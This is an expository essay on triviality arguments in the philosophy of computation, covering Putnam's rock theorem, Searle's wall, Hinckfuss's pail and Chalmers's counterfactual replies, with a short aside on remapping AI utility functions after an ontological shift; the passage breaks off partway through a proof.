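# Triviality arguments about computation, and limits on how complex an interpretation may be

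## What it means for a physical system to carry out a computation

A triviality argument about computation is an argument that, under a given account of computing, nearly every physical object carries out nearly every computation. A rock would then be running a word processor, a chess program and whatever program a human brain runs, all at once, and saying that an object runs a particular program would tell us almost nothing about the object. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle put forward the best-known arguments of this kind around 1990. Few people accept the conclusion, but there is much less agreement on where the reasoning goes wrong. Most replies propose a limit on how one may match the states of an object to the states of a computation.

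The mathematics of computation is about abstract objects. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined exactly what an algorithm can calculate, and their theorems hold whether or not anybody builds a machine. Laptops and brains are physical objects, so some further relation has to connect them to the mathematical definitions. Philosophers call that relation implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* introduces the difficulty of defining this relation with the example of a customer who pays for a computer and receives an ordinary rock. The customer should probably ask for a refund, but it is surprisingly hard to state what the rock lacks.

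### Finite-state automata

Most of the argument concerns a very simple kind of abstract machine, the finite-state automaton. It has finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, and the rule that A goes to B and B goes to A. If it starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B, and so on. This automaton has no inputs, so its starting state determines every later state.

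With inputs, the next state depends on both the present state and the input, and the machine may also produce an output. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, writes each line of such a rule as (I, S) → (S′, O), meaning that on input I in state S, the machine goes to state S′ and produces output O. For example, a lamp with a push-button has states OFF and ON, inputs "press" and "no press", and outputs light and dark. A press changes the state, no press leaves it unchanged, and the output depends on the resulting state. The rule has four lines, one for each combination of state and input. The run can now branch, because the input can differ at each step. Over four steps there are sixteen possible input sequences, and for each one the rule determines what the lamp does from a given starting state.

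A machine's trace is the sequence of states it passes through on one run. Different machines can have the same trace. If nobody touches the lamp all evening, its trace is OFF, OFF, OFF, the same as that of a lamp with a broken button. Chalmers makes the point with an automaton that has the lines A → B and B → A, along with others such as C → D and D → E. Started in A, it never reaches C, and its trace is the same ABAB that the two-state automaton produces. It matters a good deal whether an object has to match the whole machine or only a trace of it to count as carrying out the computation.

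### The implementation map

To say that an object matches an automaton, one needs an implementation map, which is a function *f* from the object's physical states to the automaton's states. Usually many physical states map to the same automaton state. Ordinary physical descriptions give a system uncountably many states and an automaton has only a few, so the map has to group physical states together or leave some out.

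The simplest account of implementation asks for nothing beyond such a map. A physical system carries out a computation, on this view, if there is some implementation map *f* that meets the following condition:

> whenever the system goes from physical state *p* to physical state *q*, the automaton's rule takes *f(p)* to *f(q)*.

For an automaton with inputs and outputs, the map has to cover those too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith named this view the simple mapping account in 2009, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to papers that Putnam wrote in the 1960s. The account is attractive because it adds almost no assumptions to the mathematical theory of computation. It also allows the same program to run on silicon, neurons or cogwheels, which most people want an account of computation to do.

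The word "whenever" in the condition covers only the changes that the system actually goes through during the period in question. If a physical state never occurs in that period, the condition places no limit on what would have followed it.

An example from the same encyclopedia entry shows the weakness. A rock lies in the morning sun, and its temperature rises from T to T+1, then to T+2 and T+3. We can map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1. The rock's history is then 0, 1, 0, 1, and every step matches the rule that 0 goes to 1 and 1 goes to 0. This is the A-and-B automaton with different names for its states, so on the simple mapping account the rock carries out that computation as it warms up. But the rock's temperature only rises, and the alternation comes entirely from the decision to group T with T+2 and T+1 with T+3.

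### One gate, two functions

Engineers routinely read physical states as symbols. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes in voltages and gives out a voltage, and it counts as computing something only because people read the voltages as 0 and 1. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate with two input channels and one output channel. The first three columns below show its behaviour, and the last two show the two ways of reading it.

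| Input 1 (volts) | Input 2 (volts) | Output (volts) | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0.2–0.7 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If the higher range stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. If the higher range stands for 0 instead, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same circuit is an OR gate. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950. For some gates, swapping the labels does not change the function. A NOT gate, for example, turns high into low and low into high, so it is a NOT gate under either labelling. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact of the matter about which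 function a circuit computes, and they do not regard this as a problem that needs solving.

The freedom to relabel is small, so it is little cause for concern. Three rows of the table have a low output and one has a high output. However we assign the labels, even separately for each channel, the outputs still split three to one. No relabelling can turn this into the table for an exclusive-or gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because that gate's outputs split two and two.

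Regrouping the output voltages, though, can make the gate compute exclusive-or. Suppose finer measurement shows that the three low outputs are 0.3 volts when both inputs are low and 0.5 volts in the other two cases. We can group the 0.3-volt outputs with the high outputs as 0, and count the 0.5-volt outputs as 1. If we read the inputs in the usual way, the gate now computes exclusive-or. No engineer would accept this grouping, since the next gate responds to 0.3 volts and 0.5 volts in the same way, but the simple mapping account allows it.

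Fresco and colleagues deal with this by listing a system's physical inputs and outputs before attaching labels to them. The list is a scientific hypothesis about the system and can be tested like any other. They warn that if the list could be chosen freely, any system could be said to compute any computable function.

### Several computations, or all of them

The gate and the regrouped gate suggest two versions of pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* sets out the now standard division between limited pancomputationalism, on which every physical system performs at least one computation, and the much stronger unlimited pancomputationalism, on which every physical system performs every computation.

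The limited claim is acceptable, though it seems to erase the line between things that compute and things that do not, which some philosophers want to keep. Even if a rock carries out some simple two-state computation while a laptop sorts a list, the difference between those computations is still a real difference between the rock and the laptop. It is even less worrying that a circuit is both an AND gate and an OR gate, because it is still not an exclusive-or gate.

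Under the unlimited claim, rocks, chairs, desktops and minds would all be computationally alike, since each would perform every computation. Shagrir illustrates the consequences for computer science with the *n*-queens problem, which is to place *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Some algorithms for it take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, and others are far quicker. If every object carries out every algorithm, a rock is already running both the slow and the fast ones, and the effort people put into finding the fast ones was wasted. A machine's algorithm also couldn't explain why it finished early, since the machine would be running the slow algorithms too.

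Anderson and Piccinini, whose book *The Physical Signature of Computation* is the subject of The Brains Blog's *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, liken unlimited pancomputationalism to the view that a block of marble already is every statue a sculptor could cut from it. They worry that this view leaves no real distinction between a surface someone merely imagines inside the block and one a chisel has made.

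Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, accepts for the sake of argument that every system implements every computation, but denies that this makes implementation trivial. The argument is that people always describe a system computationally under a particular reading that the context makes salient, and relative to that reading the description has plenty of content. For example, once an engineer has settled that high voltage means 1, it still takes a voltmeter to find out whether a circuit is an AND gate. This seems right, but the description's content then depends on the choice of reading, which raises the question of what makes some readings better than others. People who restrict the map were asking nearly the same question.

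### Why it mattered for the mind

The dispute matters beyond the philosophy of computer science because many theories of the mind rely on the notion of implementation. According to functionalism, whether a state is a pain or a belief depends on the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not on what the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of neural activity may play that role in humans. If something else played it in a Martian made of silicon, the Martian would be in pain too.

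Putnam gave functionalism its first computational form in the 1960s. He proposed that a creature with a mind has a machine table, and that its mental states are the states in that table. Each line has the same form as a line in the lamp's table: in this state, on this input, go to that state and produce that output. He preferred a version with probabilities in place of certainties. His proposal improved on behaviourism, the older attempt to define mental states by behaviour alone. A belief that it will rain disposes someone to take an umbrella only in combination with other mental states, such as a wish to stay dry. A machine table can express that dependence, because what an input leads to depends on the state the machine is already in.

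The computational theory of mind is the wider view that computation is the key to explaining the mind. Many who hold it also accept what Chalmers calls computational sufficiency, the claim that there is a class of automata such that anything that implements one of them has a mind. He adds that the ambitions of artificial intelligence rest on a claim of this kind. Computational sufficiency is also the claim most exposed to a triviality argument. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, gives such an argument for a bucket of water, which runs as follows in slightly simplified form.

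1. The bucket of water has no mind.
2. Carrying out the right computation is fundamental to the human brain's having a mind.
3. Suppose that science has found this computation, and call it M.
4. By the simple mapping account, some map matches the changes in the water to M, so the bucket carries out M.
5. Anything that carries out M has a mind.

It follows that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts the first step. The fourth step is the one that needs a proof. In 1988, Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every automaton without inputs, and he used the result to argue against his own earlier theory.

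Most defenders of the computational theory dispute the fourth step by setting stricter requirements for the mapping. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and rejects the fifth step instead. He points out that geologists have no simple sufficient condition for a lump of rock to be a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds. In his view, a theory of the mind should start from the capacities it has to explain, such as learning a language or planning, and a bucket of water has none of these capacities.

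Shagrir is less sure that dropping the fifth step is enough. If every object has every computational structure, then a theory that the brain has a certain structure is trivially true, whether or not that structure suffices for a mind. Schweizer's reply deals with the bucket, but it seems to help less when two rival programs would both produce a person's behavior and we want to know which one the person's brain is running. If Putnam is right about the simple mapping account, it implies that the brain is running both.

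### A parallel question about values

A similar freedom arises when an artificial agent's values have to be matched to a new model of the world. A utility function assigns a number to each state in the agent's model, and the agent acts to reach states with high numbers. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function expresses through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, the function is not defined on the new model's states. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes a similar matching problem for agents that learn their model from experience. The designer has to write the utility function as specifications, which are matched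 to structures in the model after the agent has learned it. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that a new state *s* has the value *U*(φ(*s*)), where *U* is the old utility function. The trouble is the same as with the rock, because if φ may be any function, it can give each new state any value that *U* assigns to some old state. For example, a φ that sends every quantum state to an old state with the right temperature gives every outcome the highest value, whatever the region's actual temperature.

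## How Hinckfuss, Searle and Putnam match any object to any computation

### Hinckfuss's pail

The bucket of water in Schweizer's argument goes back to the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, who raised it in discussion at a 1978 meeting of the Australasian Association of Philosophy. William Lycan, a defender of functionalism, had presented an early draft of a paper there, and he described the example in the published version of 1981. Hinckfuss imagined a clear plastic pail of water standing in the sun. Currents rise and sink in it, bacteria multiply, and vast numbers of molecules collide. With so many events, some might follow the pattern of a human being's program for a short time, if we match them suitably to the program's inputs, states and outputs. A functionalist would then seem committed to saying that the pail briefly has a mind.

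In Lycan's telling, the match happens by chance, which makes the example weaker than a triviality argument. A functionalist could accept that a very unlikely accident might give a pail a mind for a second. The condition about matching the events "in a suitable way" is more troubling, because if we may choose the matching after seeing what the water does, we no longer need luck. Shagrir describes the example in this stronger form, in which a suitable grouping of the water's states is enough to give the pail the functional organisation of a human agent. Hinckfuss did not prove that such a grouping always exists.

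### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall is isomorphic with the formal structure of WordStar. This means that the parts of the pattern and the relations between them correspond one to one with those of the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

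Searle offered no proof, and he changed the wording of his general claim. In 1990 he claimed that for any program, there is some sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. Taken literally, this is harmless, because a desktop computer running WordStar is such an object for WordStar. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he claimed that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. He needs this stronger version to show that his wall implements WordStar.

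The philosopher Jack Copeland proved the stronger version in 1996. As Shagrir explains it, Copeland starts with a specification, which describes the architecture of a machine and an algorithm for it. An object runs the algorithm if its parts can be labelled so that the specification is true of it. Copeland then proves that such a labelling exists for every specification and every object with enough distinguishable parts.

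The proof works for a register machine, which keeps numbers in storage cells called registers, if we allow the registers to be in different parts of the object at different times. Suppose the algorithm puts 5 in a register and then adds 1. In an ordinary computer, the same piece of hardware holds first the 5 and then the 6. In the wall, we can label one patch of molecules "register 1, holding 5" and a moment later label a different patch "register 1, holding 6", even if neither patch changes and nothing passes between them.

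### Searle's claim about observers

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably answer the wall argument, for example one that required causal relations among the program's states, or a mechanism that people can program and control. But he thought computation would remain relative to an observer under any definition. Preston points out that Searle regarded this second argument as the more fundamental.

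Searle compares computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce certain physical effects. He says that a computer, by contrast, is defined only by the assignment of 0s and 1s, and its physics is irrelevant as long as somebody can make the assignment. Computational states, he writes, are "not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". He concludes that asking whether the brain is a digital computer is unlike asking whether the heart is a pump. By 1992 he held that the claim that the brain is a computer has no clear sense, and so is not even false.

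The force of this argument depends on what one takes computing to be. Searle grants that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain that is isomorphic to a run of a text editor. He denies that having the pattern amounts to computing, just as a natural object shaped like a chair does not function as a chair until somebody uses it as one. Someone who thinks that computing is just having such a pattern can agree with him about what we could discover and still call the computation objective. But the wall example matters a great deal for this view, because we learn nothing by finding the pattern in a brain if every wall contains it too.

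### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam gave his proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. An open system, such as a rock, a wall or a person, is one that its surroundings can affect.

The proof relies on what Putnam calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, according to which an ordinary open system is in a different maximal state at every moment. A maximal state is the system's complete physical state. Putnam argues that the state never repeats because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every such system. Chalmers notes that signals from several sources might cancel out, so some systems could repeat a state. He accepts the principle anyway, because the theorem would still be striking if it covered only systems that never repeat.

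Putnam takes an arbitrary system, say a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. He sets out to show that it carries out the A-and-B automaton, which runs ABABABA over seven steps.

1. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. The first starts at 12:00 and the last at 12:06. Each includes its starting moment but not its end, so that every moment falls in exactly one interval.
2. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. No maximal state belongs to two of these sets, because the rock never repeats one.
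3. Define *a* as the state of being in *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇, and *b* as the state of being in *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Let the implementation map *f* send *a* to A and *b* to B.

From 12:00 to 12:07 the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. The mapping *f* turns this sequence into ABABABA, and each minute's change follows the automaton's rule. The states *a* and *b* are disjunctive, which means that each has the form "this or that or that" and its members need have nothing else in common. Putnam's argument requires only that the rock never repeat a physical state. The earlier example of the rock's temperature rising in the morning sun used the same method, but it depended on the rock warming steadily.

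Putnam uses the times only to pick out certain physical conditions of the rock, and *s*₁ is a set of those conditions. If the rock somehow returned to one of them at three in the afternoon, it would be in *s*₁ again. Chalmers therefore thinks that it misreads the proof to object that Putnam cheats by defining the rock's states by the clock. Putnam calls each set a region in the space of possible physical states, but it contains only conditions that the rock actually passed through. If one grain of the rock had been slightly warmer throughout, the rock would have been in none of the seven states.

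Putnam also wants the rock's being in *a* to cause its change to *b*. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain time and what the conditions at its boundary are at that time. He also assumes that physical fields vary continuously, and argues that the being could therefore work out the rock's exact maximal state. Given the boundary conditions at later times, the being could work out everything the rock did up to 12:07, including its change to *b*. Chalmers rejects this step because it relies on information about the rock's future surroundings.

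### The same recipe for a less regular automaton

The theorem also applies to automata more complex than one that alternates between two states. For example, an automaton could have eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, and find its next state by squaring the current number, adding 1, and taking the remainder after division by 11. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, then 2, then 5, and then 4, because 5 squared plus 1 is 26, which leaves a remainder of 4. From 4 it goes to 6, and from 6 back to 4. The last column of the table shows the same automaton starting from 3.

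| Minute beginning | Rock | A-and-B automaton | Arithmetic from 0 | Arithmetic from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | A | 0 | 3 |
| 12:01 | *s*₂ | B | 1 | 10 |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | A | 2 | 2 |
| 12:03 | *s*₄ | B | 5 | 5 |
| 12:04 | *s*₅ | A | 4 | 4 |
| 12:05 | *s*₆ | B | 6 | 6 |
| 12:06 | *s*₇ | A | 4 | 4 |

We get the map for the arithmetic starting from 0 by reading across the rows. The automaton is in state 4 in the fifth and seventh minutes, so the physical state that corresponds to 4 is "*s*₅ or *s*₇". Each of the other numbers in that column corresponds to a single set. The rock does the arithmetic correctly from 12:00 to 12:07 under this map, and a different map makes it do the same arithmetic from a different starting point in those seven minutes.

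In general, suppose an automaton's run over *n* steps is *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *qₙ*. We divide the period into *n* intervals, form the sets *s*₁ to *sₙ* as before, and define

> *f*(*p*) = *qᵢ* for every physical state *p* in *sᵢ*.

When the rock moves from *sᵢ* to *sᵢ*₊₁, the state that *f* assigns to it changes from *qᵢ* to *qᵢ*₊₁. This change follows the automaton's rule because we used that rule to work out the run. The run can have as many steps as we like. In classical physics the rock passes through infinitely many maximal states in seven minutes, so we could divide those minutes into a billion intervals and match a run of a billion steps.

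The Principle of Noncyclical Behavior matters because *f* must give each physical state only one value. An object with only two maximal states, X and Y, that alternate forever can match ABABABA but not the run 0, 1, 2, 5, 4, 6, 4. It would be in X in both the first minute and the third, so *f* would have to send X to both 0 and 2.

The rock only has to enter a new state at each step, and a counter can do that equally well. Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* replaces Putnam's open system with a counter that never repeats a number, and maps the odd counts to A and the even counts to B. Bishop's *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (2004) applies the same method to an automaton that cycles through three states. Counts 1 and 4 map to the first state, 2 and 5 to the second, and 3 and 6 to the third. Bishop then replaces the counter with a cup of tea and leaves the rest of the construction unchanged.

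The theorem shows that for any object that never repeats itself, any automaton without inputs, any starting state and any finite number of steps, some map makes the object's history match the automaton's trace. On the simple mapping account, such a match is enough for the object to carry out the computation. But the map need only cover the states in that run, not the whole automaton. When the arithmetic starts from 0, it never reaches 3, 7, 8, 9 or 10 in the seven minutes, and the map for that run has no physical state for any of them. Chalmers bases his main objection on such gaps.

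### Inputs and outputs

Putnam could not extend the theorem unchanged to automata with inputs and outputs. A rock has no button and gives out no light, so it cannot be a push-button lamp, however we group its internal states. He accepted that we cannot match inputs and outputs as we please, because our purposes limit what can count as an input or output. His functionalism of the 1960s had already treated inputs and outputs differently from internal states. *The Nature of Mental States* took the physical form of the sense organs and motor organs as given, but specified the internal states only implicitly, through the machine table's probabilities of moving from one state to another.

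His result for these automata is therefore more limited. Any physical system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it.

For example, compare an ordinary push-button lamp with a "counting lamp" that has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each press moves the counting lamp to the next state, and from 3 back to 0. It is lit in states 1 and 3 and dark in states 0 and 2. The two lamps look the same from outside, since both are lit after an odd number of presses. Suppose somebody presses the ordinary lamp's button twice, waits one step, and then presses it again.

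| Lamp's physical condition | Latest input | Light | Ordinary lamp | Counting lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | none yet | dark | OFF | 0 |
| *s*₂ | press | light | ON | 1 |
| *s*₃ | press | dark | OFF | 2 |
| *s*₄ | no press | dark | OFF | 2 |
| *s*₅ | press | light | ON | 3 |

The ordinary lamp is off in *s*₁, *s*₃ and *s*₄, but its maximal state is different each time, perhaps because the bulb is a little warmer or the switch a little more worn. So we can map *s*₁ to 0, *s*₂ to 1, "*s*₃ or *s*₄" to 2, and *s*₅ to 3. Under this map, the ordinary lamp goes through the states of the counting lamp in the right order and with the right outputs. It therefore counts presses up to three, although the only part that responds to a press is a two-position switch.

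The construction works because we know which inputs the machine received. Bishop explains this with a machine that Turing described, a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless somebody applies a brake. The wheel's next position depends on the brake, so its possible histories branch. Once we know the brake was off throughout, only one path is left, through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and we can match that path to an object's states just as if the machine had no input. As with the rock, the match covers only what happened, and Chalmers objects that it leaves open what the system would have done with other inputs.

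### From functionalism to behaviourism

Putnam thought that this more limited result was enough to turn functionalism into behaviourism. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, presents the two as rival answers to the question of what mental states are. What functionalism adds to dispositions to behave is the role of internal states, and Putnam's argument, as Chalmers reports it, takes that addition away:

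1. To have a certain mental state is to have a certain functional organisation, meaning that one implements a certain automaton.
2. A system implements that automaton if and only if its outputs depend on its inputs as the automaton's do.
3. So to have the mental state is just to be disposed to behave in a certain way.

The "if" in the second step is Putnam's result, and the "only if" is part of the definition of implementing an automaton with inputs and outputs.

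An actor who feels no pain might keep up a perfect pretence of it in every possible situation. Functionalists want to say that this actor is not in pain, because the behaviour comes from a plan to deceive and not from a state that plays the role of pain. If Putnam is right, they cannot say this, because some grouping of the actor's physical states gives the actor the same functional organisation as a person who really is in pain. Block argued more generally that the problems functionalists found in behaviourism also affect functionalism, and Putnam's result would be a precise example.

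A functionalist might try to avoid this by specifying inputs and outputs only by their roles, as with internal states. Shagrir points out that this makes the problem worse, because we can then regroup the inputs and outputs too, so nearly every object implements nearly every automaton. If functionalists instead specify inputs and outputs physically, only those inputs and outputs distinguish a brain from a rock. In both cases, the internal states that were supposed to set functionalism apart don't help distinguish the two. The functionalist's remaining option is to argue that only some groupings of internal states count.

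### Newman's objection to Russell

In 1928, sixty years before Putnam's book, the mathematician Max Newman made a similar point about scientific knowledge. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world outside our perceptions. On his view, we know that things out there are related in a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any collection with enough things in it can have any given structure.

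The proof relies on the fact that, in logic, a relation can be any set of ordered pairs. Suppose a family consists of one parent and two children. We can give a cup, a key and a stamp the same structure by defining a relation R that holds between the cup and the key, and between the cup and the stamp, and between nothing else. R then relates the three objects exactly as "is a parent of" relates the family members. The same procedure works for any structure and any collection of the right size. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we learn only how many things the world contains.

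Newman starts with a fixed collection of things and makes up a relation among them, whereas Putnam keeps a real relation, that of one state following another in time, and makes up the states. Almost the only condition left is that there are enough things, in Newman's case, or enough different maximal states, in Putnam's.

Newman considered the reply that only real relations should count, not ones like R that are made up for the purpose. He thought Russell was not entitled to this reply, because knowing which relations are real means knowing more than structure. Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman. He wrote that he had never really meant to say that we know only structure, and that he had been assuming some continuity in space and time between our perceptions and the rest of the world. People who want to defend the notion of implementation similarly need to say something about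 the physical states, or the relations between them, beyond the fact that a match exists.

### The map contains the computation

Each of these constructions requires someone to work out the computation without using the object. Putnam's recipe starts with the automaton's run and then assigns its states to the rock's states, one interval at a time. Copeland's labelling puts the number 6 on a patch of wall because the algorithm requires a 6 at that point. Whoever writes the map has to follow the computation's rule, so the finished map already contains the computation. The same is true of the waterfall that plays chess in a later version of the argument.

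One objection is that we can write the map only after we know which states the program went through. Bishop recalls that Douglas Hofstadter said of a similar device of Searle's, "this is not science". Bishop, who is arguing against the claim that a robot could be conscious just because of the program it runs, replies with two experiments. We run the robot once and record its inputs, then run it again from the same starting state with the same inputs. Before the second run, we already know which states the robot will go through, so we can write the map for the cup of tea in advance. The robot goes through the same states both times, and it would be odd if our knowing them in advance changed what it experienced.

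This seems right about timing. We can also write the map for a counter before we switch it on, since we know that 2 will follow 1. But in Bishop's second experiment, we know the robot's states only because the robot went through them in the first, and the tea played no part in producing them. Having the run before we write the map is what matters, whether or not the object has finished its own history by then.

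The user of a pocket calculator needs to know which keys stand for which digits and how to read the display. These rules are short and the same for every sum, and the user can learn them without knowing any of the answers. With the rock, by contrast, we have to work out the answers ourselves. To find the seventh number in the arithmetic that starts from 0, we examine the rock at 12:06, find that it is in *s*₇, and look up *s*₇ in the map. The entry is 4 because we calculated it earlier. The map has no entry for 12:07. To add one, we have to square 4, add 1 and take the remainder, then write 6 next to *s*₈.

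## Requiring the map to hold for what would have happened

A natural reply to Putnam is that an implementation map must hold for what would have happened as well as for what did. If nobody touches them all evening, a working lamp and a lamp with a broken button have the same trace, but pressing the button would have lit only the working one. We buy a pocket calculator because it would give the right answers to sums that nobody has typed in yet. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious machines, says that computers in general would not be useful tools without this reliability.

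Chalmers puts the demand in terms of strong conditionals. A strong conditional is a statement of what a system would do whenever it was in a certain state, however it came to be in that state. For an automaton without inputs, Chalmers asks for a map *f* onto all the automaton's states that meets this condition:

> for every transition P → Q in the automaton's rule, if the system is in a physical state *p* with *f(p)* = P, this causes it to go to a physical state *q* with *f(q)* = Q.

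The map now has to supply a physical state for every state of the automaton, and the condition applies to every line of the automaton's rule, including lines that were never used. Unlike the one in the simple mapping account, this condition also covers physical states that never occurred.

### Where the rock fails

Putnam's rock fails this test even for the changes it went through, because his construction covers only the surroundings the rock happened to have. Suppose the rock passes through *s*₁ in the first minute as before, but a cloud covers the sun at 12:01. The rock cools a little and enters a condition that belongs to none of the seven sets, so it was in *a* but did not go on to *b*.

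Putnam's argument that *a* causes *b* does not help, because it takes the rock's later surroundings as given. Chalmers says this is no more interesting than noting that if we fix the rock's state for the next minute, its state for that minute is fixed. Chrisley also criticizes the argument for relying on too weak a notion of causation.

The rock also fails the requirement for state changes that did not occur. The arithmetic automaton's rule takes 3 to 10, but Putnam's map for the run from 0 has no physical state for either number. We could assign 3 to a condition the rock was never in, such as being cracked down the middle, and 10 to another. But there is no reason to think that a cracked rock would go on to the second condition.

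Putnam had considered a different objection about counterfactuals. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of causation, *a* causes *b* only if the rock would not have gone into *b* had it not been in *a*. To judge that, we have to decide which possible worlds are most like the actual one, and Putnam thought this notion of similarity was even vaguer than the notion it was supposed to explain. Chalmers's conditionals don't depend on similarity, because they cover all or nearly all situations in which the system is in *a*, whether or not these resemble the actual one. He compares them with the law of gravity. We wouldn't call it a law if two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

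### A clock and a dial

Chalmers goes on to show that both failures are easy to repair. The first repair needs a clock, a part of the system that goes through a series of different states regardless of its surroundings. The second needs a dial, a part that stays in whichever of many positions it is put. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on a rock as the dial.

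The notation [*i*, *j*] stands for the physical condition in which the clock is in its *i*th state and the dial is in position *j*. If the system is in [1, *j*], it will go to [2, *j*], then [3, *j*], and so on. If the dial is in fact in position 1, the proof that such a system carries out every automaton without inputs goes as follows.

1. Map [1, 1] to the automaton's starting state, [2, 1] to the state that follows it, [3, 1] to the next, and so on.
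2. If some automaton state has not come up, choose one and map [1, 2] to it. Map [2, 2], [3, 2] and the rest to the states that follow it.
3. If states are still missing, do the same with dial position 3, then 4, until every state has come up somewhere.
4. The physical state that corresponds to an automaton state is the disjunction of all the conditions mapped to it.

For the arithmetic automaton, five dial positions are enough.

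| Clock | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 | Dial 4 | Dial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The number 10 corresponds to "[2, 2] or [2, 4]". If the system were in either state, the clock would advance and leave it in [3, 2] or [3, 4], which both map to 2. This is correct, since 10 squared plus 1 is 101, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. The same check works for every other entry except those in the last row, where the table gives no next state. Chalmers deals with the last row by assuming a clock that never runs out of new states, so each automaton state corresponds to an infinite disjunction.

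On the actual run, the dial stays in position 1. The other four columns concern only what would have happened. A dial in position 2, for example, would have stayed there while the clock ticked, so the map meets the requirement even though no part of the system squares anything.

So Putnam's theorem still holds with a small extra condition. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that automata without inputs are unsuitable for describing a mind. Their structure is too simple, because each state leads to a single path that eventually enters a cycle, and the only further structure comes from paths joining. In the table, all five columns end up alternating between 4 and 6.

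People would have acted differently if their circumstances had been different. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same series of states as a person's whole life, but Chalmers says it would not be a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of working in more than one way. He argues that someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed but can still think meets this requirement, because their brain would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex. The system that would respond to inputs is intact, and we only have to draw its boundary further in.

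### A memory of the inputs

A clock and a dial are no longer enough once the automaton has inputs. The clock advances the same way whatever the inputs are, so the system cannot respond differently to different ones. Grouping states freely does not solve this either. An ordinary lamp whose switch keeps no trace of its past is in the same physical condition before any press of the button and after two presses. For it to be a counting lamp, the map would have to send that one condition to both 0 and 2.

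Putnam's map avoided this clash because it covered only one history of presses, in which the lamp was never in the same condition twice. To meet the new demand, the lamp must be in a different condition after each possible history of presses. A part that keeps a list of the inputs ensures this. Chalmers calls such a part an input memory, and proves that a system with an input memory and a dial carries out every automaton whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as the system's do.

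Suppose a small printer in the lamp adds P to a paper strip at each step when somebody presses the button and N when nobody does. The map sends the blank strip to 0 and every other strip to the number the counting lamp would have reached after those inputs. PP and PNP both go to 2, and PPP goes to 3. If the strip reads PNP and somebody presses the button, it will read PNPP, which the map sends to 3. If nobody presses, it will read PNPN, which the map sends to 2. The counting lamp would reach the same numbers. The light comes on after an odd number of presses, as it should.

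In general, let δ(*q*, *i*) be the state the automaton enters from state *q* on input *i*, and write [*j*, *i*₁, …, *iₙ*] for the condition in which the dial is at *j* and the memory holds the inputs *i*₁ to *iₙ*.

1. Map [1], where the memory is still empty, to the automaton's starting state.
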